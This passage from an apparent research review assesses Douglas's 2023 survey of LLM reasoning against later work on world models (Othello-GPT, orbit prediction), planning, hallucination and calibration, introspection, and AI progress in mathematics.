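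Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. A shortcut may be enough to find the legal moves when few squares remain empty. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use more than one method at once.

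Other researchers then argued that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, instead of one compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which earlier work had found in a single neuron. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule does not depend on who owned those discs before the move, so it is sometimes wrong and needs correction by other neurons.

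Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. In layer 5, the sixth of eight, the trees described 913 of 2,048 neurons well. The network's accuracy stayed high when they replaced well-described neurons with their trees. This comes close to meeting Douglas's standard for that part of the network.

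However, switching off the neurons for a particular pattern often had little effect. For squares outside the centre, it cut the probability of the relevant move to less than 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% in control positions. The network evidently has other ways to find the same move.

The network can have both a world model and a bag of heuristics. The heuristics are local rules that explain how it computes its board, and the edits show that it uses the board. But we can be less sure that a network relying on such rules will handle unfamiliar situations.

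More than one network learns to represent the Othello board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards.

### Kepler or Newton?

The strongest challenge to the optimistic reading is *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). They asked whether a network that predicts well also uses the right world model when it learns something new. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999).

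All these orbits followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network a little further to predict forces and then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, doesn't include distance. When they gave a simple comparison method the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search found Newton's law every time.

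They also tested Othello by giving each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and training networks on 100 examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer pretrained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, and an otherwise identical one without pretraining scored 0.708. On a second measure, whether different boards get different labels, they scored 0.624 and 0.843, respectively. The pretrained network was especially likely to treat two boards alike when they allowed the same legal moves.

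These results are compatible with the earlier probes. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 training samples, while Vafa and colleagues allowed only 100 examples. A network might also represent the board accurately but store the order of the moves too, and use that order when it learns the random labels. In another test by Vafa and colleagues, earlier training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy at identifying which colour had more discs on the board from 75.4% to 95.6%.

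Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure with planets to the design of the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, the best linear prediction of position from the token embeddings had an R² of only 0.86, too low to compute distances accurately.

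Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The result then depended on how many past positions the network could see:

| Past positions visible | R² for Newton's forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the network was given a long history of the planet's positions, it represented the orbit as an ellipse, as Kepler had, and continued it. When it was given only two positions, it had to work out the planet's acceleration, and so the force. The version with the long history predicted orbits better, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's model.

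This weakens but doesn't overturn the conclusion that transformers can't learn physical laws. Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving every sun the same mass, so the force depends only on distance. They also relied on linear probes and did not test whether the network could apply its representation of force to a new task, which was Vafa and colleagues' original question.

### Evidence from full-scale LLMs

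Othello-GPT and the planetary networks are small and were trained on only one kind of data. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading LLMs of mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's position at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the force at the others. Most of the results were poor. But the numbers were not labeled as forces in the prompt, so the models had to recognize the physics as well as apply it.

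There is better evidence that LLMs represent facts about the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that Meta's LLM Llama-2 encodes geographical location and calendar time in a form that linear probes can read, according to *From Tokens to States* (2026). But *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites studies in which LLMs fail to track a changing situation or reason through several causal steps.

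Part of the disagreement comes from treating two abilities as one. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) separates building a representation from using it for a new task. In its experiments, a model has to infer the layout of a network of points from the prompt and then make a particular move on it, such as two steps to the right. A few example pairs show which move to make. According to the title, such examples can get a model to use a representation of the layout, so a wrong answer without them doesn't prove that the representation is missing.

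The most ambitious recent claim, about reasoning that a model does not write down, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The paper introduces a technique called the Jacobian lens, which picks out the internal representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. It presents evidence that these representations carry the intermediate steps of this reasoning, and that many different later computations can use them as input. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the thoughts that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

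If this is right, LLMs do more than apply separate rules to separate cases, because they can use one intermediate result for many purposes. That supports Douglas in his argument with Mahowald and colleagues. But it doesn't meet his standard for a problem like Minerva's, which would require identifying the actual algorithm that turns two variances into 11 and 7.

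## Which abilities did the survey find missing, and what has happened since?

Douglas thought in 2023 that LLMs lacked three abilities people use when they reason: planning, judging how far to trust a statement, and reflecting on their own workings. He gave a reason for each, so later evidence can test his reasons as well as his conclusions.

### Planning

Douglas defines planning as solving a problem by choosing a series of actions, sometimes while allowing for what others will do. It generally requires search, or trying out possible actions and comparing where they lead. A chess program judges a move by working through the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. Even AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, searched this way. An LLM has no part built for search. It also writes one token at a time and cannot take a token back if it turns out to be a bad choice,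 so Douglas expected it to be "seriously handicapped in planning".

He links this to the distinction between fast and slow thinking associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People make quick, intuitive judgments with "system 1" and use "system 2", which takes conscious effort, to calculate, reason logically and plan. In the analogy Douglas reports, LLMs do something like system 1 and are weak at system 2. The remedies he mentions add search from outside the model, for example by exploring a tree of LLM responses. He does not rule out that a network could learn to search internally.

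His argument is weaker if a model can look ahead before it writes or recover from a bad start, and researchers have since found that models can do both to some extent.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test of whether the model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to pick a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. In 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

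Outsiders can't inspect Claude's internal activity, so other researchers turned to open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans if its representation of a future word causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article is "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always chose "a". The largest model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, but did so less often when the researchers switched off its representation of the coming noun.

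Rhyme was harder, with the largest model rhyming about 60% of its couplets. Changing its representation of the rhyme sound produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the model had selected a rhyme in advance. But the rewritten line led up to that rhyme no better than the original line had, so the model was not writing towards the rhyme it had selected.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more favourable conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took couplets the models had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second lines must have been leading towards it. The two results are compatible if small models prepare for a rhyme only slightly, because a slight tendency can beat chance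 over many couplets and still be too weak for Hanna and Ameisen's comparison to detect. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that size matters in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, where only the largest model had clear information about the rhyme at the line break. Gemma-3 models had some at every size.

Choosing one word in advance is much simpler than searching through sequences of actions. Most of the progress on longer problems came from training models to make better use of a chain of thought, the intermediate steps they write out. OpenAI trained its o1 model to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a good outcome instead of for predicting the next word of an existing text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam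 for the best high school mathematicians in the United States, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the company DeepSeek, explains how such training can work. For each question, the model R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required format, and nobody graded the reasoning in between. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward r with the others in its group:

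A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A is then about 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. While solving a problem with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over its derivation from the start.

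Douglas had not allowed for this kind of revision. The model still can't delete a token, but its own text stays in its input, so it can write that a step was wrong and start again from an earlier point. He was right that next-word prediction left out an ability, which DeepSeek added through training, without a separate search component.

The most direct test of planning compares LLMs with dedicated planning programs, which use search. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight areas, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The LLMs had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers then replaced all meaningful names with random strings, which removes every clue an LLM could get from the words but makes no difference to a planning program.

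| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini often recognized four of the eight areas despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. But in the other four areas its total fell only from 141 to 134, so memory doesn't explain the result. The LLMs need clusters of specialized chips, though, while the planning programs typically need only seconds on one processor core. The planning programs are also still much better at finding the shortest plan.

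Some models still benefit from outside help of the kind Douglas described. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 solved every task in three of four test sets when it worked in a system of planning agents, but did much worse alone. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% with or without the system.

### Confidence

Douglas lists several possible reasons why LLMs hallucinate, or invent facts. They may compress their training text and lose detail, as JPEG compression does with a picture, in which case larger models should do better. They may rely on rules that don't cover every case, or they may repeat errors from the internet. He suggests that the real problem is that a model gives little indication of how far to trust a particular statement, and can't adapt its reasoning to how certain its premises are. Invention itself, he suggests, isn't the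 problem, since creativity has value.

Douglas also thinks a model needs to distinguish between kinds of truth. "Michael is a popular name" is a statistical claim that evidence can support or undermine, but "My name is Michael" is not a matter of statistics for the person saying it, and a speaker who was confused about it would lose the listener's trust. A system that learns only from statistics can become nearly certain of such a statement, but not fully certain without some further assumption. He concluded that models would need training signals beyond next-word prediction.

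Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that cleaner data alone would not solve the problem. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their proof relates writing true statements to recognizing them. Take a test in which half the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. Use the language model to sort them, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

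error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of false statements among those the model generates, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Next-word training usually makes δ small. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the model sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly, at least about 20% of the birthdays it generates will be wrong. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a larger model can't infer the ones it hasn't learned, which counts against the hope that size alone will eliminate hallucination.

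A model can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Under the usual scoring, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench.

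This explanation fits Douglas's diagnosis because it treats a model's failure to signal doubt as a fault in itself. There is also evidence that models have information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

Anthropic found part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude answers a question or declines. A circuit that is on by default makes the model decline, and recognizing a familiar name switches it off. Claude therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" representation, Claude consistently claimed that Batkin played chess. Claude can also invent an answer without this intervention when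 it recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, because familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact.

Users still see little of this uncertainty. In the tests reported by *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Given one of each, a reader who relied on the hedging would identify the wrong answer only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When a question left out essential context, such as whom or what it was about, only 5.7% of answers pointed out the gap or stated an assumption. The tests did not ask the models to express their confidence, so they may be able to do better when asked. But Douglas's complaint still holds, because it was about what models express without being asked.

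### Reflection

In computer science, reflection means that a program can treat its own code as data. For an LLM, Douglas takes it to mean working with its own internal model in words. He imagines an "interpretation engine" that automatically turns a network into a readable description, such as a circuit, a set of rules or an explanation in English, which the LLM could then take as input. He compares this to people who learn a skill by doing it, such as riding a bicycle, and only later put some of what they have learned into words.

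When R1-Zero writes "Wait", it is reviewing its written steps, which is easier than describing the computation behind them. Anthropic compared Claude's description of its computation with the computation itself. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out the last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had probably learned that explanation from human writing and learned to do the calculation separately. In another test, Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation.

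Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested self-report more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the concept was added at the layer and strength that worked best. It could do this before the concept had affected its text, so it was not just inferring the concept from its own words. But even if the model has a mechanism that detects unusual activity, that would not amount to general knowledge of its own workings.

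*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), by Belinda Li and colleagues, comes closer to an interpretation engine. Li's team trained models on tens of thousands of explanations derived from standard interpretability methods. A model generally learned to explain its own computations better than another model could, even a more capable one. These explanations can only be as reliable as the methods that supplied the training examples, and those methods are incomplete. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation on short prompts, and that a person needed hours to understand the result. Anthropic's Jacobian lens also captures only part of the computation. In none of these studies did researchers complete Douglas's loop by giving a model the description of its workings and testing whether it then reasoned better.

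### Douglas's view in March 2025

By early 2025 Douglas was more optimistic about reasoning. In *AI in math and theoretical physics*, a talk at Harvard on 11 March, he said the new reasoning models had reinforcement learning in common (Douglas, 2025). He explained that nobody can judge a solution one token at a time, so training needs another source of reward, ideally a computer that can, for example, check a proof. In the survey he had mentioned reinforcement learning mainly in connection with games.

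He still saw reliability as a limit. If an assistant makes errors at a rate ε per step, he said, it can manage arguments of only about 1/ε steps without help. With ε = 1%, that is about 100 steps. If errors are independent, the chance of making none is about 90% over 10 steps (0.99¹⁰), 37% over 100 and 0.7% over 500. The rule assumes that errors go uncorrected. An assistant that caught and fixed nine of every ten would have an effective error rate of 0.1% and could manage about 1,000 steps, which is why the self-correction that o1 and R1-Zero learned is so important for mathematics.

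Douglas based his forecast on computer chess. Chess programs improved by about 54 rating points a year. They could compete with masters (around 2200 points) in 1992, and by 2004 ordinary computers reliably beat the best grandmasters (around 2800). He and Sergiy Verstyuk had combined AI benchmarks into an index and converted it to the chess scale by treating a rise from 50% to 95% as 400 points. The index rose about as fast as the chess ratings had. Douglas concluded that mathematical research could go through a similar transition between 2025 and 2035. His timeline, which he called "hard to believe," was that AI could become a good mathematical assistant by 2026 or 2027, develop strong research abilities five years later, and match the greatest mathematicians in history after another five.

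The analogy with chess is loose, as Douglas admitted. Chess has one rating scale and a clear winner, while a benchmark index mostly measures success on problems that people have already set. He also thought that computers had not yet discovered any mathematics by themselves, so there was no starting level from which to extrapolate their progress in discovery.

### Mathematics in 2026

According to Douglas, LLMs and the best other systems in mid-2023 could find 20–80% of the proofs in standard benchmarks, but still failed on some that looked easy. He later showed an example from one of these benchmarks, MiniF2F. The task is to find a possible value of a/b + b/a − ab for two nonzero numbers that satisfy ab = a − b. Over a common denominator, the expression is (a² + b² − (ab)²)/ab. Replacing (ab)² with (a − b)² leaves 2ab/ab, so the answer is 2.

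In *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, Chu (2026) reports from a panel discussion at MIT that by late 2026 companies were using thousands of AI agents on a single problem and solving in hours questions that had occupied mathematicians for decades. Bryna Kra, a mathematician at Northwestern University, told the audience that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous century.

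Computer-checked proofs offer a way around the 1/ε limit. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so errors can't accumulate unnoticed. It also provides the kind of signal beyond statistics that Douglas asked for in the survey. In the March 2025 talk, Douglas said it was very possible that even a highly capable AI mathematician would use proof checkers, for the same reasons people do.

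On Douglas's chess timetable, strong research ability would not arrive until about 2031 or 2032. The pace the MIT panel discussed suggests that this was too cautious, at least for solving problems people have already set. But answering mathematicians' open questions doesn't meet his test for discovery, which required a system to build on its own discoveries indefinitely and keep producing new and interesting statements.
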